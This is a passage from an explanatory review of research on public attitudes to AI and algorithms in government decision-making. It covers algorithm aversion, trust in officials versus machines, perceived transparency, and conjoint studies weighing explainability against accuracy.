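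Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list several causes besides concerns about accuracy, including a desire for agency and a negative moral or emotional reaction to being judged by an algorithm. The desire for agency would help explain why Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can modify its output, even slightly. This finding is encouraging for algorithms that assist officials, who can adjust a recommendation, but less so for claimants, who can't adjust anything unless there is an appeal.

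### When the decision is more serious

Most of the laboratory tasks had low stakes and objective answers. Researchers have recently asked about decisions that could do someone real harm, and found more resistance to algorithms. For *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (2025), Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries. Participants chose between a human and an algorithmic decision-maker in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. Strong majorities in every country preferred the human. A short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced the majority by 11 percentage points.

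*Do people like algorithms?*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Sunstein and Reisch, reports a much closer result, with the groups they tested splitting about evenly between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. Sunstein and Reisch called those findings highly preliminary, and the later work deserves more weight because its samples represented whole populations. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat any single percentage as the public's view of algorithms. Different scenarios could explain part of the gap.

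Good experiences with algorithms were also associated with greater acceptance in the six countries. People who had such experiences tended to prefer the algorithm to a human after reading about its data, reversing the usual preference. Experience put people off algorithms in Dietvorst's laboratory research, but participants there received a report on every miss, which almost never happens outside a laboratory. People who use a route planner or a spam filter rarely find out how often a better answer was available. The survey showed only that experience and preference go together, so people who already like algorithms may also remember their encounters more fondly.

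*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a Hungarian experiment in which 2,100 people read about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Participants were randomly assigned to read about decisions made with human involvement or decisions supported by an automated AI system. People trusted the human version more in every area except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had an open personality. Because each participant saw only one version, the result doesn't depend on people comparing a human with a machine and feeling that they ought to pick the human.

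Investment may be the exception because it resembles the laboratory tasks, with a number to predict and a clear measure of success. But none of the four areas involved decisions by a government office, and people may want different things from an official than from a doctor, including a way to complain.

In at least one experiment, people preferred AI to a human for a decision much like those governments make. The online study, reported in The Engineer's *New research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions*, was run by researchers from Portsmouth University and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. It tested redistributive decisions, which determine how to share money between people. Participants may have preferred AI because people worry more about favouritism than about being understood when money is being divided, whereas with a medical diagnosis they would worry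 more about being understood.

#### Routine and complex administration

Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in the UK and Japan about uses of AI that are closer to ordinary government. Respondents rated their support for AI "performing simple routine tasks in public administration" and "performing complex tasks in public administration" on the same five-point scale as the questions about politicians. The analysis covered 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan.

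| | Simple routine tasks | Complex tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 2.72 | 2.23 |
| Japan | 3.08 | 2.75 |

Pickering and colleagues found people more open to AI for routine tasks than for complex work, but only the Japanese figure for simple tasks is above the scale's midpoint of 3, and only slightly. British people were, on average, lukewarm even about simple tasks. They were still much more receptive to AI doing complex administration than to AI making decisions for politicians, which scored 1.40 in research by the same team.

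Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as complex. Many complex tasks involve discretion, meaning the rules leave the official room to choose, but a task can have one without the other. Calculating a pension from 40 years of contributions is complex, yet it may leave no room for choice. Waiving a late fee is a simple decision that may be entirely up to the official. A survey that varied complexity and discretion separately would show whether people object to AI handling difficult cases or to AI exercising discretion. The aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks suggests discretion would matter more.

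### Does distrust of officials become confidence in machines?

People who think officials are biased or corrupt may support replacing them with AI if they expect it to be free of those faults. There is evidence that this happens under some conditions.

In experiments with more than 1,400 people on the allocation of scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and considered AI more capable of it than humans. They still preferred a human to make the allocation, but this preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to the biases a human might have.

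A much larger experiment shows that comparing human recruiters with AI can easily shift people's worries about discrimination. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, a team led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel surveyed more than 11,000 people in eight European countries through YouGov's panels. Respondents said how likely they thought human recruiters and an AI system were to discriminate against them when they applied for a public-sector job. The researchers randomly varied the order of the questions.

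People who answered about AI first were more worried about discrimination by humans than people who answered about humans first. Those who answered about humans first were less worried about discrimination by AI. Stoeckel interprets this to mean that people pay closer attention to the shortcomings of human decision-makers once AI is a conceivable alternative. The study was preregistered (the team recorded its plans before collecting data), and because the question order was random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

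Both effects could also arise because people keep their two answers close together, without thinking any harder about human bias. Suppose that people asked about only one decision-maker would rate their worry about AI at 6 out of 10 and about humans at 4. Someone who has just answered 6 for AI might raise the human score to 5, and someone who has just answered 4 for humans might lower the AI score to 5. Stoeckel's interpretation would be considerably stronger if people started out more worried about humans than about AI. The university's announcement gives the direction of the effects but not the starting levels or the size of the changes.

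Under either explanation, AI looks better when compared with a human recruiter than when judged alone. But respondents rated their risk of discrimination rather than choosing who should decide. Stoeckel says only that the comparison could make people more open to AI in some contexts. The resource experiments suggest that it could, provided the human's faults are vivid enough.

Corruption may be one such fault. Noah Castelo has argued that people are less averse to algorithms when they perceive corruption. This makes sense, since software has no personal finances or relatives to benefit. People also tend to prefer AI to humans for checking that others comply with moral rules, apparently because they assume it has no ulterior motives. Enforcing an existing rule is a narrower task than making a judgment, so people may be more comfortable handing it over. However, confidence in AI as a cure for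 corruption is justified only if someone honest controls it.

Political opponents can make people more accepting of AI, as corrupt officials can. Liberals are more accepting of AI in policymaking when the policy concerned leans conservative, and conservatives when it leans liberal. This supports the suspicion, raised by the Israeli and British polls, that people warm to AI when the other side is in charge. People also consider the AI more impartial in those cases, although the AI itself is no different, so at least some of the belief in its impartiality seems to come from wanting the status quo disrupted. It is therefore risky to infer from a poll that people support AI because they think it is impartial, since some may think it is impartial because they support it.

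#### Choosing a welfare reviewer

If distrust of officials reliably led people to trust algorithms, people with reason to expect unfair treatment from officials should trust algorithms. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a conjoint experiment. They asked 970 Americans to imagine applying for welfare and to choose who should check the application. Each participant saw three pairs of reviewers, who could be government employees or algorithms and had different amounts of training. The employees also varied by race and gender. These features were assigned at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

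Reviewers were 10.3 percentage points more likely to be selected if they were government employees instead of algorithms. Training had a larger effect: five or six years of it raised the chance of selection by 29.8 points compared with less than a year, for human and algorithmic reviewers combined. That effect is rather large given that the profiles described training in only a few words, and it suggests that many people cared more about signs of competence than about whether the reviewer was human.

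Gaozhao and colleagues predicted that Black and female participants would prefer an algorithm to an official of a different race or gender, but found no evidence for this. Black participants preferred a Black official to an algorithm, but showed no clear preference between an algorithm and an official of another race. Women treated male and female officials much alike when the alternative was an algorithm. The result for Black participants gives the distrust theory a little support, because participants generally preferred officials to algorithms and that preference faded here. But the estimate is less precise because it is based on fewer choices, and it doesn't show that Black participants preferred the algorithm.

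Participants thought government employees were more likely than AI to apply equity in their decisions, and saw no difference in how consistently the two would apply rules. These ratings also don't fit well with the common assumption that people see machines as fair and impartial. The timing of the experiment, October 2020, may have affected the results. So may the word "equity", which people may read as adjusting for someone's circumstances rather than just ignoring who they are.

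#### Trust in the government that runs the AI

The strongest evidence against the distrust theory comes from the survey of Britain and Japan. In both countries, people who trusted government more were more supportive of AI in simple and complex administration. If people turned to AI because they distrusted government, those with less trust should have been more supportive.

The link between trust and support for AI was modest. Before accounting for attitudes to AI, Pickering and colleagues estimated that each extra point of trust, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.134 points more support among British people for AI in simple tasks. That is a difference of about 0.8 points on the five-point support scale between people with the lowest and highest trust. After they accounted for fear of AI, belief in its benefits and confidence in using it, the estimate fell to 0.063 per point of trust, or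 about 0.4 across the whole scale. With these attitudes included, the link was no longer statistically significant for complex tasks in the UK. In Japan it weakened but remained significant for both kinds of task.

Belief that AI has many beneficial applications predicted support much better than trust in government did. Moving from the bottom to the top of that scale was associated with about 2.1 points more support for AI in simple British administration. Trust may still matter. It might lead people to expect good things from AI, in which case adjusting for those expectations removes part of trust's effect. Or generally optimistic people might both trust the government and like AI. A single survey can't separate these possibilities, but none of them implies that people who distrust government are especially keen on AI.

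The two sets of findings may differ because people were answering different questions. Stoeckel's respondents compared AI with human recruiters on one fault, discrimination. The resource experiments also drew people's attention to human bias before they chose. Pickering and colleagues asked whether people supported AI in public administration, without mentioning the official it would replace or anything that official might do wrong. With no official to compare AI against, people probably relied more on their view of the government running the system.

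So the distrust theory fits people's answers about which decision-maker is more likely to take a bribe or discriminate. It sometimes also fits their answers about who should decide, if they are already thinking about those dangers. Trust in government better predicts whether people will support a ministry's plan to use AI. When people are asked who should make a serious decision, with no particular fault in mind, most will probably still choose a human.

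The same person could hold all three attitudes. A contractor who has lost tenders to a minister's friends might expect software to score bids more fairly than the procurement office does, and still oppose the ministry's plan because the minister's friends would supply the software. An experiment could test whether confidence in AI depends on who controls it by telling some respondents that the procurement office controls the system and others that an independent court or auditor does. If distrustful people wanted AI only in the independent version, that would show that their confidence did depend on who controlled it.

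## Whether people expect machine decisions to be easier to see into

Most people don't expect AI to make more transparent decisions than humans, but a sizeable minority do. In an American survey, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues asked 5,000 people whether humans or AI make more transparent decisions about individuals. They reported in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), published by the research organisation RAND, that 47% of those with an opinion said humans, 28% said AI and 26% saw no difference. The question covered companies as well as governments, so "humans" included recruiters and loan officers as well as officials.

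### How the answers shifted

Everyone had first read two stories with an unhappy ending. In one, an employer rejected a well-qualified job seeker after a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's unemployment claim as possible fraud and refused it. The researchers decided at random, separately for each story, whether respondents read about a human or an AI algorithm. This made a large difference to how people later compared humans and AI in general:

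| Stories with an AI decision-maker | Humans more transparent | AI more transparent | No difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.4% | 36.8% | 27.8% |
| One | 44.4% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| Two | 60.8% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

People who had read only about humans split almost evenly, and AI's lead of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. Reading about two bad AI decisions nearly halved the share who chose AI. The stories therefore had a large effect on the overall figure of 28%, and the first row is probably closer to what people thought before reading them.

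Even the first row could be misleading, because those respondents had just read about humans treating two people badly, which may have made AI look better. This effect was probably small, because among people who read about a human decision, those who thought it unfair were no more likely than those who thought it fair to call AI more transparent. Everyone read the stories before answering, so the survey can't show what people would say unprompted. The expectation does seem fragile, because two short stories weakened it.

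Of the same respondents, 58.5% said AI makes less biased decisions, and 22.9% said humans do. About twice as many people expected AI to be less biased as expected it to be more transparent.

Distrust of authority didn't seem to lead people to expect more transparency from AI either. Of the people with little or no confidence in the US courts and legal system, 26.6% thought AI was more transparent, compared with 28.5% of those with high confidence, though confidence in the courts is only a rough measure of trust in officials. Answers varied more with income and age. AI was chosen by 35.5% of people with household incomes of at least $100,000 and 24.5% of those below $50,000, and by 30.5% of people aged 18 to 34 and 21.8% of those aged 56 and over.

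### The same decision under two labels

Treyger and colleagues also asked whether the decision-making in each story was "not transparent". Of those who read that an AI had rejected the job seeker, 60% agreed, compared with 50.9% of those who read about human-resources staff. For the unemployment claim, the story closest to an official's work, the figures were 60.2% for the algorithm and 45.8% for the agency's officials. (The report's text puts the gaps at about 4 to 10 points, but its table gives 9 and 14.)

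The AI and the humans disclosed the same things. In the hiring story, the employer explained its method in almost identical words whether an algorithm or a member of staff made the assessment. Respondents had no more information about the staff, yet they were less likely to criticise the staff's transparency. In the unemployment story, some respondents had already read about an AI rejecting the job seeker, which probably widened the gap in transparency ratings, as it did for fairness ratings.

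People may have called a process "not transparent" partly to express general disapproval. Among those who thought the hiring process unfair, about 70% called it not transparent, with no significant difference between the AI and the staff. Among those who thought it fair, the table implies that about 40% said this of the AI and 46% of the staff. The overall gap arose because far more people thought the process unfair when the AI ran it (65.3%) than when the staff did (23.4%). They may have thought the AI's process unfair because they couldn't see into it, or they may have disliked it and agreed with whatever criticism came next. In the unemployment story, a gap of 10 points remained even among those who thought the process unfair, so general disapproval is less likely to explain the whole gap there.

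Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, ran a stricter test of the label at the University of Toronto. They showed 179 online workers ten loan applicants, each with a short profile and a predicted chance of repayment. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. The predictions were identical under both labels and came without reasons. Four of the ten gave almost no chance of repayment to applicants who had repaid their loans.

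At the end, participants who had seen the "model" rated their understanding of the predictions lower than participants who had seen the analyst (d = 0.41 standard deviations). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had seen the analyst would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. Participants also rated how understandable each prediction was as they went along. These ratings differed in the same direction (d = 0.31), but the difference was not statistically significant.

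Before the first wrong prediction, people rated the analyst and the model about equally on every question, including whether the predictions were understandable. After it, the model's ratings fell more than the analyst's, although the difference in understandability was again not statistically significant. In a version where all four errors affected women, the first error lowered the model's understandability rating much more than the analyst's (d = 0.85), but that comparison included only about 90 people.

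People apparently felt they understood a prediction as long as it seemed right, and began to wonder how it was made once it proved wrong. They could imagine a hasty reading or a prejudice behind an analyst's mistake, but may have had no such explanation for a model's. If so, an AI that officials introduce with a promise of transparency might seem transparent until its first well-publicised mistake.

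### Two measures that don't quite fit

Political scientists use the term "throughput legitimacy" for the quality of the process that turns what citizens want into policy, including whether policymakers are accountable, effective, open to consultation and transparent. It differs from input legitimacy, which concerns citizens' influence, and output legitimacy, which concerns results. Because throughput legitimacy includes transparency, an experiment on it seems well suited to testing whether people expect machine decisions to be easier to see into.

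Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran an experiment in Germany in April 2019. They gave 572 people a short text about the European Union's annual budget, then about €160 billion. Participants read one of three randomly assigned versions: that politicians decided the budget, that an algorithm decided it alone, or that politicians passed decisions suggested by an algorithm. All three groups saw the same pie chart of the spending, so only the decision process differed.

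But participants rated only whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate, and none of the questions mentioned transparency. The three other items the researchers originally planned (just, reliable and trustworthy) would not have covered it either. The questions therefore measured general approval of the process, even though the concept includes openness.

On that measure, the algorithm alone scored about 0.35 points lower than politicians on a five-point scale. The mixed arrangement scored about the same as politicians and significantly higher than the algorithm alone. The paper's text misstates which of its hypotheses these numbers support. Starke and Lünich had predicted that the algorithm would score low, partly because people would find it opaque. The result fits that prediction, but participants could equally have objected to an unelected machine setting a budget, no matter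 how transparent it was. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 59% had been through higher education, so they don't represent Germany as a whole.

A more recent survey covers transparency, but about agencies' use of AI rather than the AI's decisions. For the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people in member countries answered questions in 2025 about how government agencies might use AI in future. On average, 34% were confident that agencies would be transparent about how and where they used it. More were confident that AI would bring better tailored services (43%) or lower costs (42%), and about as many were confident of fair treatment (35%).

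Someone could doubt that a ministry will admit to using AI and still believe that the AI itself would be easy to question. The survey didn't ask how open people think agencies are without AI, so the 34% could be higher or lower than the figure for ordinary government. At the least, few people seem to assume that adopting AI will make agencies open.

### Why people think they understand a judge

People may see humans as more transparent than machines because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested this in *The Human Black-Box* by asking people for explanations, a technique psychologists use to expose false confidence. People tend to feel they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it.

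In one experiment, 400 online participants read about decisions to release prisoners on parole. They first rated how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm evaluates the risk of reoffending, on a scale from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). They then had to explain the process step by step, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something, and rate their understanding again. Another experiment used the same steps for a radiologist or an algorithm examining scans for osteoarthritis, a joint disease.

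| | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining | Average fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 4.64 | 3.26 | 1.38 |
| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.23 | 0.72 |
| Radiologist | 4.17 | 3.11 | 1.06 |
| Algorithm examining the same scans | 3.23 | 2.72 | 0.51 |

After people tried to explain the decision process, their ratings of how well they understood it fell about twice as much for the human as for the algorithm in both cases (d = 0.38 for the judge and 0.42 for the radiologist). The final ratings were similar and did not differ significantly, so the human's initial advantage had been mostly an illusion. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes an earlier set of experiments that also included recruiters. In every scenario, people first claimed to understand the human better, and having to explain the process lowered their ratings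 of the human more than their ratings of the algorithm.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people project their own way of thinking onto other humans, so that when asked how a judge assesses a prisoner, they imagine doing it themselves and mistake that for knowledge of the judge. The parole figures in the table come from participants who had read that even ordinary people are good at assessing this risk. Participants who read that ordinary people are very bad at it claimed no better understanding of the judge (3.76) than of the algorithm (3.99). In the radiology experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. This lowered their initial rating for the radiologist to 3.25 but had no significant effect on the rating for the algorithm.

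Officials might lose this advantage if people see them as remote or unlike themselves. A claimant who has never met a caseworker may find it hard to imagine the caseworker's reasoning, and may feel that a human decision is no easier to see into than a machine's. Even so, people in these experiments felt they understood the algorithm at most as well as the human decision-maker. In another experiment, about recruiters who assess video interviews, they felt they understood the algorithm less well. They rated their understanding of an ordinary recruiter at 5.61, of a recruiter they had just described as different from themselves at 4.58, and of an algorithm at 4.09.

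People in that experiment also said they would trust a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's if they had failed the screening, by 4.05 to 2.88 on a seven-point scale. The difference in felt understanding statistically accounted for a little over a third of that gap. That result is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons, since people who already trust recruiters may also feel that they understand them. Young suggests another reason for trusting human experts: becoming a judge takes years and is highly competitive, so people may assume that a judge's methods are sound without knowing them.

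The illusion doesn't seem to be limited to one team's method. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, also found it for medical decisions. People in their experiments thought they understood human healthcare providers' decisions better than an algorithm's, and this contributed to their reluctance to use medical AI.

All these experiments measured how well people thought they understood a process, which is only part of transparency. Someone may have no idea how a judge thinks but still expect written reasons. Lower ratings also don't prove that people knew nothing, since writing out an explanation is hard even for someone who understands the subject fairly well. But the results are a reason for caution about the RAND figures, because some of those who called humans more transparent may have been reporting a feeling of familiarity.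 Whether officials are in fact more transparent depends on how well they explain their decisions in practice.

People also want more explanation from algorithms than from human decision-makers. In three other experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues asked whether the decision-maker should have to explain what information it considered and how it weighed that information. Demand was higher for an algorithm than for a judge (5.79 against 5.17 out of 7), a recruiter (5.66 against 4.73) or a radiologist (5.77 against 5.43). Wanting an explanation is different from expecting one, and people may want more explanation from algorithms because they don't expect to understand them otherwise. A government that promises a transparent AI is therefore offering something people want, but it will need to convince many of them that it can deliver.

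### AI candidates and chatbots

Some promoters of AI in politics have offered a different kind of openness. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve", with an AI avatar that voters could question about policy at any hour. He proposed to use those conversations to shape his platform and, if elected, to sit in Parliament himself and vote as constituents wished.

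AI Steve's main promise was that voters could reach the candidate and influence what the candidate did, which is closer to input legitimacy than to being able to see how a decision came about. The avatar could talk to every voter who had a question, which few human candidates can do. But voters who can question an avatar at any hour don't necessarily learn how it composed its answers, or how thousands of conversations became one policy. Starke and Lünich also asked about influence, and participants rated the algorithm lower than politicians by about half a point out of five. Their algorithm did not talk to anyone, however, so participants might have judged an AI Steve differently.

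The same reservation applies to most of the evidence on expectations. The RAND stories featured software that screened candidates and flagged claims, and the Toronto model produced only a percentage. Someone who now uses a chatbot every day may picture an AI that gives its reasons in plain language and answers follow-up questions. That AI could seem more transparent than a caseworker who can't be reached by phone.

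The Collective Intelligence Project's participants trusted chatbots more than AI companies. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports that the project lists AI's ability to explain complex issues in accessible language among the possible reasons for public trust in it. This is only a suggestion, and it mostly concerns AI that advises or informs.

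There is better evidence that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found this effect in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* and attribute it to a sense of empowerment. People can ask a chatbot for an explanation at any time, so chatbots could plausibly have the same effect. That would make AI seem more transparent without anyone learning more about how it decides.

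*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay about people who turn to language models for personal advice, argues that a model's fluent, orderly reasons easily create an illusion of understanding. It cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of its behaviour, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. A claimant could likewise feel well informed after talking to a benefits chatbot and be just as poor at predicting the next decision.

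Chatbots have probably made it easier to believe that a machine will explain itself, but none of these studies measured whether more people now believe it. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the RAND question with a description of the AI that people now know, and ask about access and explanation separately.

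## How much transparency counts when people judge a decision

Most people say they want transparency when a survey offers it, because they give up nothing by agreeing. It is harder to find out whether they would accept more mistakes or a higher price to get it. Their willingness to do so affects how much a government gains by promising transparent AI, and whether transparency could explain why some people support AI decision-makers.

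*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), which covers the Pittsburgh area, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about how little the government discloses about its algorithms. This was the most common concern, although only 8% said they were aware of public algorithms in use. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found that 61% of people would be more comfortable with AI if they could get information on how it makes decisions.

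People want transparency more for some decisions than for others. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 170 Americans to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was for AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Across 20 uses of AI, the typical answer was 4. It was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures.

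Far fewer people choose transparency when they can name only one priority. For Verasight's *Above all, Americans want government AI to be unbiased* (2023), 2,000 US adults chose the most important thing about using AI in government decisions. Lack of bias came first with 31%, followed by accuracy with 27%, accountability to elected officials with 16%, and being understandable with 12%. Only cost-effectiveness and "other" scored lower, at about 7% each.

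People outside the 12% may still care about transparency. Somebody who puts lack of bias first may want to see how the system works to check for bias, and accountability to elected officials is difficult without some openness. Still, the poll suggests that more people care about transparency as a means than as an end. Lack of bias was the top priority, and the RAND respondents were about twice as likely to think AI less biased than humans as to think it more transparent. Expecting less bias is therefore a more likely reason to support AI than expecting more transparency.

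### Working out what people would give up

On a rating scale, people can rate every feature as important. Conjoint experiments, like the earlier one on welfare reviewers, avoid this by asking people to choose between options whose features vary at random. Researchers then infer from those choices how much each feature matters.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a benefits office wants software to find claims it had refused by mistake. People choose between pairs of systems, which can differ in how many of every 100 mistaken refusals they find and in whether they explain their findings. When both systems find the same number but only one explains its findings, 60% of people choose the one that explains. When one finds ten more mistakes and the systems are otherwise the same, 73% choose the one that finds more.

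A common way to compare these figures is to assume that each system has a utility, U, a score for how attractive it is, and that choices depend on the difference:

share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

Rearranging the formula gives the difference in utility from the shares:

U_A − U_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

The explanation is then worth ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Finding ten more mistakes is worth ln(73/27), or about 0.99, which is roughly 0.10 per mistake. Dividing 0.41 by 0.10 gives a trade-off rate of about 4, so people would split evenly between a system that explained itself and one that explained nothing but found four more mistakes per 100. If the latter found ten more, its advantage would be 0.99 − 0.41 = 0.58, and about 64% would choose it.

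A real experiment varies all the features at once and independently, so a statistical model can separate their effects. The resulting trade-off rate is an average, so it may combine people who would give up an explanation for almost nothing with people who would never give it up. It also assumes that every extra mistake found is worth the same, which may not hold far outside the range people saw.

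### Giving up transparency for better predictions

Two German studies with more than 3,000 participants in total put such a price on transparency. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, first asked people about software that predicts burglaries so that police know where to patrol. Participants made ten choices, each between two algorithms and having no algorithm at all. The algorithms varied in four ways:

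- **Effectiveness:** they predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- **Transparency:** only the software company could see how the algorithm worked, or the police also understood its general logic, or independent experts tested it thoroughly.
- **Involvement:** the people concerned had no say in the design, gave their opinions, or had to consent.
- **Cost:** each household paid €6, €12 or €18 a year.

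Either kind of transparency made an algorithm more attractive, but effectiveness mattered most. Letting the police understand an algorithm's general logic increased its appeal about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100. People preferred a cheap algorithm that predicted 10% of burglaries to no algorithm, even if it was completely opaque and nobody outside the company had a say in it.

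The second study repeated the policing experiment and added software that predicts skin cancer. Some participants saw algorithms that caught 5% to 15% of cases, and others saw algorithms that caught 85% to 95%. Transparency was worth about 4 percentage points of effectiveness in the low range and more than 6 in the high range. The results were similar for policing and cancer.

König and colleagues conclude that people will trade transparency away for small gains in effectiveness. The gains are small in percentage points, but some are large in practice. Going from 5 predicted burglaries to 9.5 nearly doubles the number the police could prevent. Catching 91% of cancers instead of 85% reduces the number missed from 15 per 100 to 9. The first study's figures imply that if two algorithms differed only in transparency, about two-thirds of people would choose the transparent one. So people did value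 transparency a fair amount, though less than the largest improvements in effectiveness.

It is also unclear how well people could judge the effectiveness figures. Those who saw very poor algorithms were no more likely to reject them than those who saw very good ones. Telling people that a human expert would predict only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference either. They seem to have compared the numbers on the screen with each other, so a wider range of numbers might have changed how much effectiveness they would give up for transparency.

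The biggest limitation in applying these studies to public decisions is how they defined transparency. The police or independent experts learned how the algorithm worked, but the public saw nothing, and nobody received an explanation. This may be why people valued a thorough expert test no more than general knowledge within the police. Participants were also choosing as taxpayers who would benefit from fewer burglaries. Somebody whose street the software had marked for extra patrols might choose differently, and König and colleagues expect people to care more about transparency when an algorithm has harmed them.

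### Explanations for the person affected

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,213 US adults. Each person judged five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme, with nine features that varied at random. Proposals were more acceptable when they included explanations of decisions, notice to those affected, the option of a hearing and human involvement. Accuracy had the largest effect on how efficient people thought a proposal was, while the policy area had the largest effect on how fair and acceptable they thought it was.

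This result need not conflict with the German one, because a feature can make a proposal more acceptable and still matter less to people than accuracy. Haim and Yogev asked people to judge proposals, whereas the German participants had to choose between algorithms. People can approve of a proposal because it offers a hearing without deciding what they would give up to get one. The studies also tested different features. An explanation or a hearing gives something to the person affected, while an expert test only reassures them that somebody else has examined the algorithm.

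A newer experiment helps separate these possibilities because it included explanations, expert audits and error rates in the same choices. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The table shows how much each change raised a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over its other features.

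| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human then decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
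| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent experts audit the system for bias | 6.8 |

An explanation had a little under half the effect of removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues caution against reading such comparisons as exact trade-offs, but the order of the effects is informative. The explanation had nearly twice the effect of the audit, which supports the idea that people care more about transparency when it reaches them personally.

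Giving an explanation made up for less than half of the appeal a system lost when the AI decided alone. On average, then, these job seekers would choose a human who explained nothing over an AI that explained its decision, if the error rate and everything else were equal. An employer could also have a human decide and explain the decision, so promising an explanation gives AI an advantage only if people expect the human not to give one.

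Participants valued the explanation about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, even though explanations could help applicants spot mistakes and so might be expected to matter more when mistakes are more common. People may see an explanation as a matter of respect, or they may doubt that it would get a mistake corrected. The sample came from Prolific, the same paid survey site that the Collective Intelligence Project uses, and did not represent all job seekers. Benefit claimants might care more than job applicants about both errors and explanations, because a rejected applicant can try another employer but a claimant has only one government to apply to.

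### Medicine and other decisions

Researchers who ask people directly whether accuracy or explainability matters more get conflicting answers. NatCen reports that the British public put explainability first, and Global Government Forum's *License to build*, on public attitudes to AI in government, reports the same preference. But when Nussberger and colleagues made participants choose, the participants gave up explainability for accuracy, particularly when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. Those were the same situations in which people had rated explainability as most important.

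The type of decision explains some of the disagreement. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each made up of 18 people who studied the question for five days before voting. They considered three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The juries favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in two scenarios outside healthcare.

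People who imagine running the system make a similar distinction. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation to use in medicine, hiring, finance or law. They favoured performance over transparency more in medicine than in the other fields. Having to justify a decision did not affect their choice, which is surprising because a manager who must defend a decision would seem to need a system that can explain it.

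The jurors wanted explanations partly because they help people learn and improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant can use the reasons to prepare a better application, whereas a patient mostly needs the right diagnosis. This may also be why the German studies found little difference between policing and skin cancer, since the transparency they offered gave the people affected nothing to learn from in either case. A benefit claim is closer to a job application. The claimant can gather better evidence if the letter states what was missing, and, unlike in medicine, there is often no later test to show whether the decision was right.

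Nussberger and colleagues note that making AI easier to interpret only sometimes reduces its accuracy. The experiments made people choose between interpretability and accuracy in order to measure their preferences, so the results don't prove that a government has to sacrifice one for the other.

### What disclosure does to trust

Other experiments give people a decision and vary how much they learn about it. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested access and explanation in two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The official had little discretion in the visa case and a lot in the fraud case.

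Explanation increased trust more than access did, which fits the earlier point that someone can have complete access to a system and still not understand its decision. Explanation also increased trust in the human decision-maker, so a ministry that explains its algorithm may lead people to trust its staff more too. But the effects were not robust across the two cases, so an explanation that increases trust after a visa refusal may do less for someone suspected of fraud.

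A larger experiment, run online, found no general benefit from transparency. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, showed 929 people scenarios in which an AI allocated resources. The outcome was either good or bad for the participant, and the amount of information about the process was low, balanced or high. The researchers expected the balanced version to do best because they thought too little information would leave people guessing and too much would overwhelm them.

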